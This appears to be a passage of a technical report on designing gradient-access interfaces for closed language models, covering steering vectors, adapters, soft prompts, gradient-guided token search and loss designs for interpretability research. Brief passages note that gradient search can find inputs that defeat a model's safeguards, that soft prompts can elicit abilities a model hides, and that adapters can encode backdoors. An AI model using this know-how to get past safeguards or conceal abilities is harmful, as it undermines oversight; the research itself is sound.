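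Strong steering can also damage other abilities. Cao and colleagues found that their persona vectors changed accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test by at most 0.5 percentage points on Llama-2-7b-chat and 1.2 points on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues tested concept vectors on school mathematics problems, which require several steps of reasoning, and got very different results:

| Model | No steering | Vector at every token | Vector at four prompt tokens |
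|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.0% | 8.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0% | 6.6% | 78.2% |

These vectors all used the likelihood objective. A prompt asking for the same concept did even less damage, with accuracies of 61.0%, 88.6% and 93.4%. On AxBench itself, the best four-token vectors scored slightly above prompting on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B, but below it on Gemma-2-9B.

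A prompt is usually the place to start for someone who only wants different output, and gradient access is hard to justify for that purpose. A researcher who wants to study a known behaviour inside the model can next try a difference-of-means vector, which needs only activations. Gradient access is justified when that vector fails, when there are no contrasting examples to average, when a reward is the only training signal, or when a safety claim depends on how far steering can push the model.

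### How far an adapter-training service can stand in

Some developers already let customers train adapters, small sets of extra weights, on models whose own weights stay private. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, is a service built around adapter training. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes a layer's output from Wx to Wx + B(Ax), where A and B are small matrices and W stays fixed.

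At rank 1, the smallest size, A reduces to a single vector a and B to a single vector b, and the adapter adds (a · x)b. The direction is constant, as with a steering vector, but the strength depends on the input x. The gradient for b is therefore a weighted sum:

gradient for b = Σ (a · x(t)) g(t)

In the three-position example, the gradients before steering were (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), which sum to (3, 2). If a · x is 1, −1 and 2 at the three positions, the gradient for b is (3, 1). It is guaranteed to equal the sum only if a · x is 1 at every position.

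In practice, adapters often end up close to steering vectors. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studied cases where fine-tuning on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour much more widely. In many of them, the LoRA adapter essentially added a constant vector, and training a steering vector directly had the same effect. This held even for backdoors, which seem to need a change that depends on the input. A researcher who can read activations with and without such an adapter could use the average difference as a steering vector.

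The dependence on x matters more in other cases. In the reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics, LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps between steering vectors and full training. Cai and colleagues found that LoRA kept working near the output, where fixed vectors did poorly. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video models, compared vectors with LoRA adapters of the same size. The adapters recovered detectably more of the effect of supervised fine-tuning than the vectors did, but there was no detectable advantage for reinforcement learning.

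LoRA's extra flexibility doesn't always help. Wu and colleagues found that, with RePS, LoRA scored higher than a vector on Gemma-2-2B (0.798 against 0.756 at layer 10) but lower on Gemma-3-27B (0.982 against 1.269). They suspect that a longer search over settings would have improved the LoRA results.

Cao and colleagues found that scaling or reversing a LoRA adapter did not give the graded control they got from a vector. But they trained the adapter for only two passes through the data and in one direction, and the vector for twenty passes and in both directions, so the comparison doesn't show whether adapters are inherently harder to scale.

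A closer substitute is a trainable bias on the output of an MLP layer. The layer adds this bias to the stream at every position, so in models that don't normalize the output first, it is exactly a steering vector and has the same summed gradient. The gradient for a bias earlier in the layer is different because it first passes through the layer's own weights. But a standard training service applies the output bias at every position, which rules out the four-token method, and BiPO requires the service to reverse the bias's sign between updates. Mack and Turner's objective also requires the service to expose later activations and let the backward pass start there.

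## Optimizing soft prompts and text: gradients at the input

A steering vector changes an activation partway through the model. Researchers can also optimize the input, either as a soft prompt or as text. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors placed where token embeddings would go, and gradient descent can adjust it directly. Text is harder to optimize because tokens can't change in small steps, so researchers can use the gradient only to choose candidate tokens, which they then have to test with forward passes.

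### Training a soft prompt

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) described the simplest version, prompt tuning. The researcher holds a matrix with one row per prompt position, each as wide as a token embedding. The service places these rows before the embedded text, runs the model, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each row, summed over the examples in the batch.

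The gradient for a soft prompt of 20 rows of 8,192 numbers takes up 0.66 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Computing it takes more work than for a steering vector in a middle layer, because the backward pass has to go through every layer. The server also can't reuse early activations between updates, because the text attends to the prompt from the first layer onwards.

Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on T5, a family of Google models, using eight language-understanding tasks. At 11 billion parameters, it matched training all the weights, but it did worse on smaller models. Their standard prompt had 100 rows, though going beyond 20 added little. The largest model did well with one. They trained each prompt for 30,000 updates, which would take about 17 hours at two seconds per call.

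Starting each row from a real token's embedding helped the smaller models. A researcher without the embedding matrix can do this by naming a token and training only the offset from its embedding. The soft prompt is then a set of steering vectors, one for each placeholder token in the text. Researchers can therefore train soft prompts through a steering interface if it includes the embeddings among its sites and accepts a different vector at each position. Users of Petals, a system that spreads a model across many people's computers, already train prompts that stay on their own machines. The specification should define exactly where the vectors are added, since some models, including Gemma, rescale embeddings after looking them up.

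### New words and hidden abilities

A soft prompt can be a single new word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed adding a word to a model's vocabulary and training only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma-3-4B-IT. They added a request for "a {new word} answer" to ordinary questions and trained the embedding on answers with a chosen property, such as flattery or brevity. Across seven properties, the new word closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples.

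The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. For a word trained to produce one-sentence answers, it gave "lack" as one synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though "lack" doesn't seem to be the right word. The same request also cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Replacing the new word with the model's longer description closed 83% of the gap on average, but only 32% for a word trained to make the model use "like" more often. A model's description of a vector is therefore worth testing before anyone relies on it.

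Hewitt and colleagues generally got better results from a loss that compares preferred and rejected answers than from the likelihood of the preferred answer alone. They also tried a penalty to stop the embedding vector from growing unusually long. A researcher can compute this penalty locally because it depends only on that vector.

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) uses soft prompts to measure how far a model is from a target behaviour. The aim is to discover abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out, including in models that might hide them. The demonstrations cover language, chess and pathfinding.

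As with steering vectors, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the training. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) argues that soft prompts can bring out existing skills but can't teach tasks that need new attention patterns. If a head gives two words weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a soft prompt takes half of its attention, those weights fall to 0.3 and 0.2. Their ratio stays the same, and the prompt only adds a fixed direction to the head's output.

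But even an untrained model can contain machinery that a soft prompt can use. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained soft prompts for a small transformer with random weights. With these prompts, the transformer predicted coin flips almost as well as the best possible predictor, but only up to the sequence length used in tuning. So a soft prompt's success doesn't prove that the model learned the task in its original training. As a control, an evaluator can run the same procedure on a model with random weights.

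Genewein and colleagues also compared soft prompts with text directly. They trained a small transformer on flips of coins with random biases, then looked for a six-item prompt to prepare it for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No sequence of six flips was enough, because even after one head in six, an ideal predictor estimates the chance of heads at (1 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 25% and remains uncertain about the coin's bias. Six trained vectors produced optimal predictions for this coin, but not for a coin chosen at random from a 20% coin and an 80% coin. Training the weights produced optimal predictions in that case.

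### Reading a soft prompt

A trained vector can be interpreted by finding the tokens with the nearest embeddings, but there is good reason to distrust this method. Lester and colleagues found that these neighbours often had related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", though whole prompts made little sense. Later, *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) trained soft prompts whose nearest tokens closely matched an arbitrary text, with accuracy within 2% of the best soft prompt for the task. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), replacing the vectors with their nearest tokens usually produces gibberish and loses all the improvement.

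This is partly because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens occupies only 256,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the model is trained only on those points. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* that soft prompts lie in regions of this space separate from those of natural language.

Asking the model what a soft prompt means seems more promising than looking up the prompt's neighbours. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, insert a soft prompt's internal representations into another forward pass and have the model describe them. The descriptions were often accurate, and became more accurate as the soft prompt got better at its task. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a researcher's project page, reports that training the vectors inside a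 sentence makes them easier for the model to describe. Hewitt and colleagues also trained their new words inside a sentence. Ramati and colleagues' method requires the service to overwrite activations, but asking about a new word only requires generating text with its vector in the input.

### The gradient of a token choice

To optimize text, a researcher needs to know how the objective would change if one token replaced another. The choice of token can be written as a one-hot vector e, which has one entry per vocabulary item: 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. If E is the embedding matrix, then the embedding is

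x = Eᵀe

This multiplication simply selects a row. But it also makes sense when e contains fractions, so the objective L has a derivative with respect to e. If g is the gradient at the embedding, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂e = Eg

Each entry is the dot product of one token's embedding with g. The estimated effect of replacing the current token c with token w is the difference between two entries:

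(E(w) − E(c)) · g

This is attribution patching at the embedding, with another token's embedding as the replacement value.

For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens with embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). The current token is A, and the objective is L = 2x₁x₂ − x₁, which equals −1 at A. The gradient is (2x₂ − 1, 2x₁), so g = (−1, 2) at A.

| Token | Entry of Eg | Estimated change in L | True change in L |
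|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | +3 | +1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | +4 |

The estimate correctly identifies B as an improvement but misses C, which is better. Embeddings are far apart, and the objective can curve a lot between them, so the scores are only good for proposing candidates.

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced this estimate to find changes to individual characters that would make a text classifier mislabel its input. The alternative, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, is to run a separate forward pass for every possible swap. A 12-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 600,000 passes.

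*AutoPrompt* (2020) applied the estimate to whole tokens. It looks for a few words that make a model give the right label when added to every example. At each step it computes the gradient over a batch and keeps the k tokens with the highest scores at one position. It leaves out E(c) · g because that term is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking. Scoring the whole vocabulary takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass.

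The estimate is still in use. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose token swaps that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training an imitator.

### What the service must return

A researcher who has the embedding gradients g but not the embedding matrix E can't score any tokens, so the service has to reveal E or do the multiplication itself. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,304-dimensional embeddings. For a 12-token prompt at 16-bit precision, the full scores take up about 6 megabytes, compared with 55 kilobytes for the embedding gradients. Returning only the 512 best tokens at each position reduces the scores to 6,144 numbers, which is enough for most search methods.

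An interface that returned both full scores and raw gradients would reveal the embedding matrix E. Each gradient and its scores give one linear equation for every row of E, so 2,304 linearly independent gradients determine the whole matrix, apart from rounding. About 192 prompts of 12 tokens could be enough. Soft prompts require raw gradients at the embeddings, so a developer who wants to support both methods and keep E private should return only shortlists of tokens, preferably without their scores.

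The service also needs to evaluate many candidate prompts at once. These forward passes are usually short and can run in parallel, but each round of the search has to wait for the previous one. Providers restrict access to these gradients partly because people can use them to search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards.

Some prompt optimization papers use the word "gradient" figuratively. In Pryzant, Iter and colleagues' *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), the "gradients" are written criticisms of a prompt, which a language model uses to edit the prompt. The method requires only ordinary text access.

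### Text that excites a neuron or feature

The usual way to find out what a neuron or feature responds to is to run a large body of text through the model and look at the passages that activate it most. A researcher can instead optimize a prompt to activate it. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, do this with evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), which maximizes

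f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of the prompt's tokens)

Here f(t) is the activation that prompt t produces. The second term penalizes text that the model finds improbable, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their experiments on Pythia-12B, the search works as follows:

1. Start with eight random 12-token prompts and eight values of λ.
2. Run each prompt forward and backward, and score every vocabulary item at every position.
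3. Keep the 512 best tokens at each position.
4. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist.
5. Run all 256 variants forward, and keep the best one for each value of λ.

The search repeats steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds and occasionally restarts from a single prompt to escape dead ends. That makes 2,400 backward passes and 76,800 candidate evaluations, which took about 200 seconds on one GPU. A remote researcher who needs two calls per round, one for the shortlists and one for the evaluations, would make 600 calls, which would take 20 minutes at two seconds each. Running the loop on the server would avoid most of that delay.

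The objective is an internal activation, so a service that offers only cross-entropy can't support this search. For a neuron, the backward pass starts at the neuron with a cotangent of 1. For a sparse-autoencoder feature on the residual stream, the researcher can supply the feature's encoder vector as the cotangent, which gives the gradient of the feature's strength before the nonlinearity. After the nonlinearity, an inactive feature has a gradient of zero, so the search would have no direction to follow. Attribution uses the decoder vector instead.

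The penalty term complicates the scores because each token is both an input to the model and a target for it to predict. The penalty's derivative with respect to e therefore includes each candidate's log-probability as well as the part that flows through the embedding. A service that returns only Eg omits the log-probabilities.

### What these prompts have shown

Thompson and colleagues found that one Pythia-12B neuron responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish word "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie example" also activated it strongly. They would have needed to scan a very large dataset to find some of these. But the neuron's strongest responses don't fully describe it, since many unrelated prompts produced activations of up to 5. The highest activation also varied widely between runs, from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 random starts.

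In *ContextBench* (2025), Graham, Stevinson and colleagues extended EPO and tested it on 205 autoencoder features from Gemma and Llama models. One extension has GPT-4o rewrite the current prompts every 50 rounds. The other keeps the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of the rest, then has a second language model fill in the gaps. This method requires the activation at every token, not just the maximum.

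Among reasonably fluent prompts, the original EPO produced higher activations than the top dataset examples for 95% of features, and the gap-filling version beat EPO on 60%. The prompts also exposed mistakes in the features' published descriptions. One feature turned out to respond mostly to the number "1", and another that seemed to detect recent celebrities responded even more strongly to famous people from the past.

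*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) provides the best test so far of how much the gradient contributes. It compares four methods on 486 features in Gemma 2 2B. One is a beam search, which uses no gradients and builds prompts by adding likely next tokens and keeping the best results. Another uses gradient-guided swaps like EPO's, but without a fluency penalty. The paper's own method, also called ADAPT, starts with a beam search, then chooses between gradient-guided swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions.

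| Method | Share of features on which it beat EPO | Share on which ADAPT beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no gradients | 50.2% | 84.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps, no fluency penalty | 63.2% | 70.4% |
| EPO | n/a | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | 78.6% | n/a |

Beam search, which uses only forward passes, did about as well as EPO. It did better than gradient-guided swaps in late layers and worse in early ones, which helps explain why combining the two methods worked so well. EPO ran for only 50 rounds here, compared with 300 in the original experiments, so these results may understate its potential.

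Graham and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with EPO ahead of unpenalized swaps on 92% of features. The results probably differ because Graham and colleagues considered only prompts within a range of fluency, which excluded most of the unpenalized ones, while Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations.

The token scores were very noisy. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled swaps from the top 1,024 candidates, improvements were spread almost evenly across the ranking, although the highest ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The scores were also too low for useful punctuation and formatting tokens. A service should therefore return many candidates, and supply the model's next-token probabilities as a second source of them.

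### How far from ordinary text?

Search without a fluency penalty usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, symbols and fragments of words, but this gibberish can still be informative. In *ADAPT*, three raters, one of them an author, rated how clearly prompts showed what each of 60 features responded to. Prompts with higher activation tended to be rated clearer (a correlation of 0.645), and adding a fluency penalty to the gradient-guided swaps did not significantly change the ratings.

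Optimized prompts are unlike the text a model normally receives. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, optimized strings to produce the same continuations as ordinary prompts, and found that the optimized strings relied on tokens that were rare in the training data. Simple classifiers could accurately distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a small number of the model's activations. But setting the most distinctive activations to zero generally affected both kinds about equally, so it isn't clear that the model processes optimized strings by a separate mechanism.

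The optimizer searches all possible strings for the highest value of the objective, and nearly all of them are strings no one would write. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text, using 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. EPO reached higher values when any string was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when they required roughly normal fluency. An optimized prompt is good evidence of what can activate a neuron or feature, but a researcher who wants to know what usually does still needs to run ordinary text through the model and read the activations.

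## Are gradients of fixed losses enough?

Every method so far needs an objective, such as a logit difference, the likelihood of a response or the activation of a neuron. The simplest objective for a service to offer is cross-entropy, because developers already train their models with it. If the service can return gradients at whichever site a method needs, cross-entropy is enough for most attribution work and some steering, but not for objectives inside the model, such as a neuron's activation.

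How far it goes depends on what else the service accepts and returns. Four designs cover the range, from weakest to strongest:

- **Weighted cross-entropy:** the researcher chooses target tokens and gives each one a weight.
- **Custom log-probability loss:** the service also returns the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens, and the researcher can use any differentiable function of them.
- **Logit access:** the service returns the logits of the whole vocabulary and accepts a cotangent at the logits.
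- **Cotangent input:** the service accepts a cotangent at any site the researcher can read, including the logits.

### Weighted sums of log-probabilities

Tinker, the adapter-training service, already accepts several target tokens at each position. Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* defines the loss as

loss = −Σ w(t, k) × log p(t, k)

where p(t, k) is the probability of the kth target token at position t, and w(t, k) is its weight. With one target per position and every weight equal to 1, this is ordinary cross-entropy.

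The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so this loss covers any weighted sum of log-probabilities. A logit difference is such a sum, because the normalizing term is the same for both tokens and cancels. In the toy output layer, with h = (1, 0), the gradients are:

| Objective | Gradient at h |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of A | (0.425, −0.155) |
| Log-probability of B | (−0.575, 0.845) |
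| Difference between them | (1, −1) |

The last row equals the gradient of the logit difference from the first section. Each log-probability gradient is the token's own unembedding row minus the average row, (0.575, 0.155), so subtracting B's gradient from A's cancels the average. To get this result from the loss, the researcher weights A by 1 and B by −1, then flips the sign of the gradient because the loss has a minus sign.

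The identity also holds at every earlier site, because both routes start the backward pass with the same cotangent, (1, −1, 0). It holds under the modified rules of RelP and GIM too, since those rules change only how the cotangent propagates back from the logits.

If a service allows only one unweighted target per call, a researcher who wants the gradient of a logit difference must request two gradients and subtract them. This can lose precision. If two gradient entries are near 100 and differ by 0.1, the 16-bit format bfloat16 may round them to the same number, since its values in that range are 0.5 apart. Subtraction is impossible if the service returns only a shortlist of tokens, as it might for prompt search. Accepting weights is better, and the specification should explicitly allow negative ones.

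Weighted cross-entropy is enough for a lot of research. It covers the reward-weighted updates used to train steering vectors, where the weights were 0.75 and −0.25, and the logit difference that *Beyond Patching* gives as an example of a task metric. *Beyond Patching* uses no corrupted prompts. Its method differentiates with respect to the model's weights and averages over paraphrases of each prompt, so it needs gradients at a different site but no new kind of objective.

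### Any function of the returned log-probabilities

Some objectives aren't weighted sums of log-probabilities. For example, to test whether GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, Hanna and colleagues added the probabilities of the endings 42 to 99 and subtracted those of 00 to 41. This objective is nonlinear in the log-probabilities because a probability is the exponential of a log-probability.

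Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes how Tinker handles such cases with the same cross-entropy loss:

1. The server runs the model forward and returns the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens.
2. The researcher's machine computes the loss and its derivative with respect to each log-probability.
3. It sends these derivatives to the server, which uses them as weights on the log-probabilities.
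4. The server runs the model forward again, then backward from the weighted sum.

The result is exact because of the chain rule. If L is the researcher's loss and x is the activation, then

∂L/∂x = Σ (∂L/∂ log p(k)) × (∂ log p(k)/∂x)

Once the forward pass has computed the log-probabilities, the first factor in each term is a fixed number. The weighted sum has a different value from L but the same gradient at that point. Any change to the prompt or steering vector makes these numbers out of date, so the researcher has to repeat all four steps.

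In the toy layer, take the objective p(A) − p(B), which is 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.420. The derivative of a probability with respect to its own logarithm is the probability itself, so the weights are 0.665 and −0.245. The gradient at h is

0.665 × (0.425, −0.155) − 0.245 × (−0.575, 0.845) ≈ (0.423, −0.310)

As a check, moving h to (1.01, 0) raises the probability difference by 0.0042.

Thinking Machines gives the example of a multiple-choice question where the loss compares only the four answer letters. Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, with 0.2 left for other tokens. Dividing by their total of 0.8 gives 0.125, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If B is correct, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693, and its derivatives with respect to the four log-probabilities are 0.125, −0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. These sum to zero, so the normalizing term cancels here as well. Moving probability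 from other tokens to the four letters doesn't change the loss if the letters keep their proportions.

The loss can also combine several texts. BiPO, the steering method that compares a target response with its opposite, needs the total log-probability of each. In the earlier example, steering had raised the target's log-probability by 8 and lowered the opposite's by 2. An update that reduces the loss weights every token in the target response by about 0.027 and every token in the opposite response by about −0.027.

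According to Thinking Machines, the custom method takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss. This fits a service that trains adapters or returns activation gradients, where a forward pass and a backward pass take about equal computation. The custom method adds a forward pass, making three passes instead of two. It can also take up to three times as long because of how Tinker schedules the operations. At that rate, the 107-minute BiPO run from the section on steering would take more than five hours. A developer who expects heavy use of one objective should make it a built-in loss.

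Other companies have adopted the same design. Fireworks AI advertises support for "any objective function", but the researcher's function receives only the log-probability of each token. Baseten's *Loss functions* says that the setting for input type accepts only log-probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* describes Tinker's custom option as an arbitrary loss over log-probabilities. All three services use the gradients to train weights, but researchers could define objectives in the same way for an interface that returned activation gradients.

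Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning with a custom loss function in their white-box access tier, and log-probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data in the grey-box tier below it. But if a fine-tuning service accepts signed weights, an evaluator who can read log-probabilities can already build a large class of custom losses. An access agreement that withholds custom losses may therefore restrict the evaluator less than it seems to.

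### What log-probabilities leave out

A single raw logit is out of reach in general, because different models can have the same log-probabilities and different logits. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves that adding one vector to every unembedding row leaves all probabilities unchanged. For example, adding (0, 1) to each row of the toy layer gives:

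| | Original rows | Shifted rows |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Gradient of log p(A) | (0.425, −0.155) | (0.425, −0.155) |
| Gradient of A's logit | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The two versions have the same log-probabilities and log-probability gradients for every h, so a researcher who has only those can't tell whether the gradient of A's logit is (1, 0) or (1, 1).

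The exception is a model whose unembedding rows sum to zero, as the original toy rows do. A token's logit then equals its log-probability minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. In the toy layer, that average has a gradient of (−0.575, −0.155). Subtracting it from the gradient of the token's log-probability, (0.425, −0.155), gives the gradient of the logit, (1, 0). The researcher would need to know that the rows sum to zero and would have to include every token as a target.

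Losing raw logits probably matters little for attribution. A component that raises every logit equally has no effect on the model's output probabilities, but attribution to any single logit would give it a large score. The *HookedTransformer* documentation for TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, describes an option to center the unembedding for this reason.

The lack of support for full-vocabulary objectives is a more serious gap. Chlenski and colleagues note that the interfaces to leading closed models offer log-probabilities for only a handful of likely tokens, if any. The test about years needs 100 particular tokens, some of them unlikely, so a service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens may not support it. A service can support the test by letting researchers name 100 targets.

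KL divergence needs every token. It measures how far the model's probabilities p are from reference probabilities q:

KL = Σ q(i) × (log q(i) − log p(i))

If the reference distribution q is held constant, the gradient of the loss is a sum of log-probability gradients weighted by the reference probabilities. An example in Tinker's documentation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one using only the larger model's 20 most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. The resulting gradient is only approximate, though it may be good enough for training.

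The error can be large when the missing tokens hold a substantial share of the reference probability. Suppose the reference probabilities in the toy layer are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The exact gradient of the KL divergence at h is (0.275, 0.055). If the service leaves out C and rescales the other two, the gradient becomes (−0.050, −0.220), so both entries have the wrong sign. C's current probability is already below its reference value of 0.2, but the shortened loss sets its target to zero, so minimizing that loss would lower the probability further. This case is extreme because C holds a fifth of the reference probability.

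Researchers can reduce the error in two ways:

- They can treat all the missing tokens as one, with probability 1 − Σ p(k). This requires a custom log-probability loss. It is exact in the toy layer, where only C is missing, but in a real vocabulary it ignores how probability is spread among the missing tokens.
- They can draw targets at random from the reference distribution. The resulting gradient is correct on average but noisy.

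Baseten faces the same problem with a reinforcement learning loss that depends on the distribution each answer was sampled from. By default, its service records the 128 most likely tokens at each position, and users can ask for up to 256, or for up to 64 random draws instead. The estimate from the most likely tokens is exact only if the user restricts sampling to those tokens.

Logit access removes the approximation but can require large transfers. For a vocabulary of 256,000, the logits at one position take up about 0.5 megabytes at 16-bit precision, which is manageable for a one-token answer. A 200-token response requires about 102 megabytes of logits, and the cotangent sent back is the same size. KL divergence is therefore a good candidate for a built-in objective.

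Even complete logits don't help with an objective inside the model. Suppose two neurons read a two-entry activation x:

n = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

m = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

and the output objective is 3n + m. At x = (1, 1), its gradient is 3 × (1, 2) + (2, −1) = (5, 5). A researcher who wants to know what excites n needs (1, 2), which the total doesn't reveal. The gradient of the output at n is 3, but this measures how the output depends on n, while the researcher is asking how n depends on x. Prompt searches for neurons, and steering vectors trained to change later activations, all need gradients of this internal kind.

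### Supplying the cotangent

A service can support all of these objectives by letting the researcher start the backward pass. The researcher reads the activations y at one or more sites, computes any differentiable function F(y) locally, and sends the server the derivative of F with respect to each activation. The server backpropagates these derivatives, called cotangents, to the site where the researcher wants the gradient. In the two-neuron example, a cotangent of 1 at n gives a gradient of (1, 2) at x.

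An objective can depend on several sites at once. Suppose x = (1, 2), an early activation is y = x₁x₂ = 2, a later one is z = y² = 4, and the researcher's objective is F = yz = 8. The steps are:

1. The researcher computes the cotangent at z, which is y = 2, and the cotangent at y, which is z = 4.
2. The server carries the cotangent at z back to y, multiplying it by the slope 2y = 4, which gives 8.
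3. It adds the researcher's cotangent at y, for a total of 12.
4. It carries this back to x, which gives 12 × (x₂, x₁) = (24, 12).

This is correct, since F equals (x₁x₂)³, whose derivatives at (1, 2) are 24 and 12. The researcher has to treat y and z as separate inputs to F when computing the cotangents. If the cotangent at y also included y's effect on z, the server would count that effect twice.

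The same argument works for any number of sites, so cotangent input covers every objective that is a differentiable function of activations the researcher can read. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass, however complicated the function is. A researcher running EPO, a prompt search that combines a neuron's activation with a fluency penalty, could send one cotangent at the neuron and others at the logits in the same request. Sending them together matters if the service returns only a shortlist of token swaps, because the researcher couldn't combine two separate shortlists into the correct one for the full objective.

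Linear objectives, such as a neuron's activation or a logit difference, don't need the first forward pass, because their cotangents are known in advance. For these, a service should accept a short list of positions and values, so that researchers don't have to upload a 256,000-entry vector of nearly all zeros.

The server never has to run the researcher's code. As with Tinker's custom losses, it receives only arrays of numbers, and it can check their shapes before using them.

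The method is also well tested on a single machine. Sentence Transformers, a library for training models that turn text into vectors, uses it to save memory. The library computes the vectors in small groups without storing what a backward pass would need, then calculates the loss for the whole batch and saves the gradient at each vector. It then runs each group again and starts the backward pass from the saved gradients. A remote interface would do the same, with a network between the loss and the model.

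Cotangent input doesn't provide exact second derivatives, such as those in the Hessian-vector correction. The researcher still has to approximate them from gradients at two nearby activations, or the service has to differentiate its own backward pass.

### When the objective is the problem

A service can compute a gradient correctly and still return nothing useful if the objective doesn't suit the method. The clearest example is KL divergence from the unpatched model. Researchers like it because it works for any task without a list of right and wrong answers, but it fails with plain attribution patching. As Syed and colleagues explain, KL divergence is zero when nothing is patched and can never be negative, so the clean run is at its minimum, where every gradient is zero.

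In the toy layer, let the clean hidden state be (1, 0) and the corrupted one (0, 1), which swaps the probabilities of A and B. Patching in the corrupted state raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.421. The gradient estimates are the dot product of the change, (−1, 1), with the gradient at different points:

| Where the gradient comes from | Gradient at h | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Clean state | (0, 0) | 0 |
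| Halfway between | (−0.226, 0.195) | 0.421 |
| Corrupted state | (−0.421, 0.421) | 0.841 |

The halfway estimate is exact here because of the symmetry between A and B. In general, a researcher would average several points, as EAP-IG does. The clean run's gradient is zero at every site, so choosing a different component or adding more prompts doesn't help. Rounding may also leave tiny nonzero scores, which a script would rank even though they are meaningless.

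*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) scales a trained adapter's contributions and measures the KL divergence from the model with the adapter at full strength. The main analysis averages gradients over seven steps along this path. The study's measure, a difference in similarity between attributions, was 0.26 with seven steps and 0.31 with four. With one step it was only 0.06 and the confidence interval included zero, so a researcher who used one step could have missed the effect.

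Log-probability has a milder version of the same problem when the model is already confident. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the correct one leads by 7 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.9991. The slope of its log-probability with respect to the logit difference is then 0.0009. If a patch reverses the lead to −7, the log-probability falls by 7, but the gradient predicts a fall of about 0.013. With the logit difference as the objective, the gradient at the logits predicts the change of −14 exactly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the log-probability of the correct answer and handles near-zero gradients with EAP-IG. In a case like this, a different objective may help without the extra passes that EAP-IG requires.

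*How to use and interpret activation patching* raises further objections to probabilities and log-probabilities. As logits change, probability moves quickly near even odds and slowly elsewhere, so it exaggerates some effects and hides others. Log-probability can't distinguish a patch that favours the right answer from one that raises both the right and wrong answers. In the toy layer, adding 1 to the logits of both A and B raises A's log-probability by 0.059 but leaves the difference between the two logits unchanged.

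The guide favours the logit difference, a sensible default when there are two clear candidates. But the difference can miss a failure that the log-probability would catch. If a patch lowers the logits of A and B by 5 each, their difference is still 1, but C now has a probability of 0.94. Researchers can guard against this by also requesting the gradient of log p(A), which needs no stronger interface.

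The objective also determines which components a circuit includes. On the word-category task, EAP-IG with KL divergence outperformed even exact patching, but Hanna and colleagues warn that it may have done so by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer. Such a circuit would reproduce the model's score but give an incomplete account of how the model reaches it.

### Which methods need which design

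Changing a method's objective can change which interface it needs. The table lists the most common objectives and the weakest design that supports each one, assuming the service also provides the interventions and backward rules each method requires.

| Method | Site differentiated | Objective | Weakest design that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
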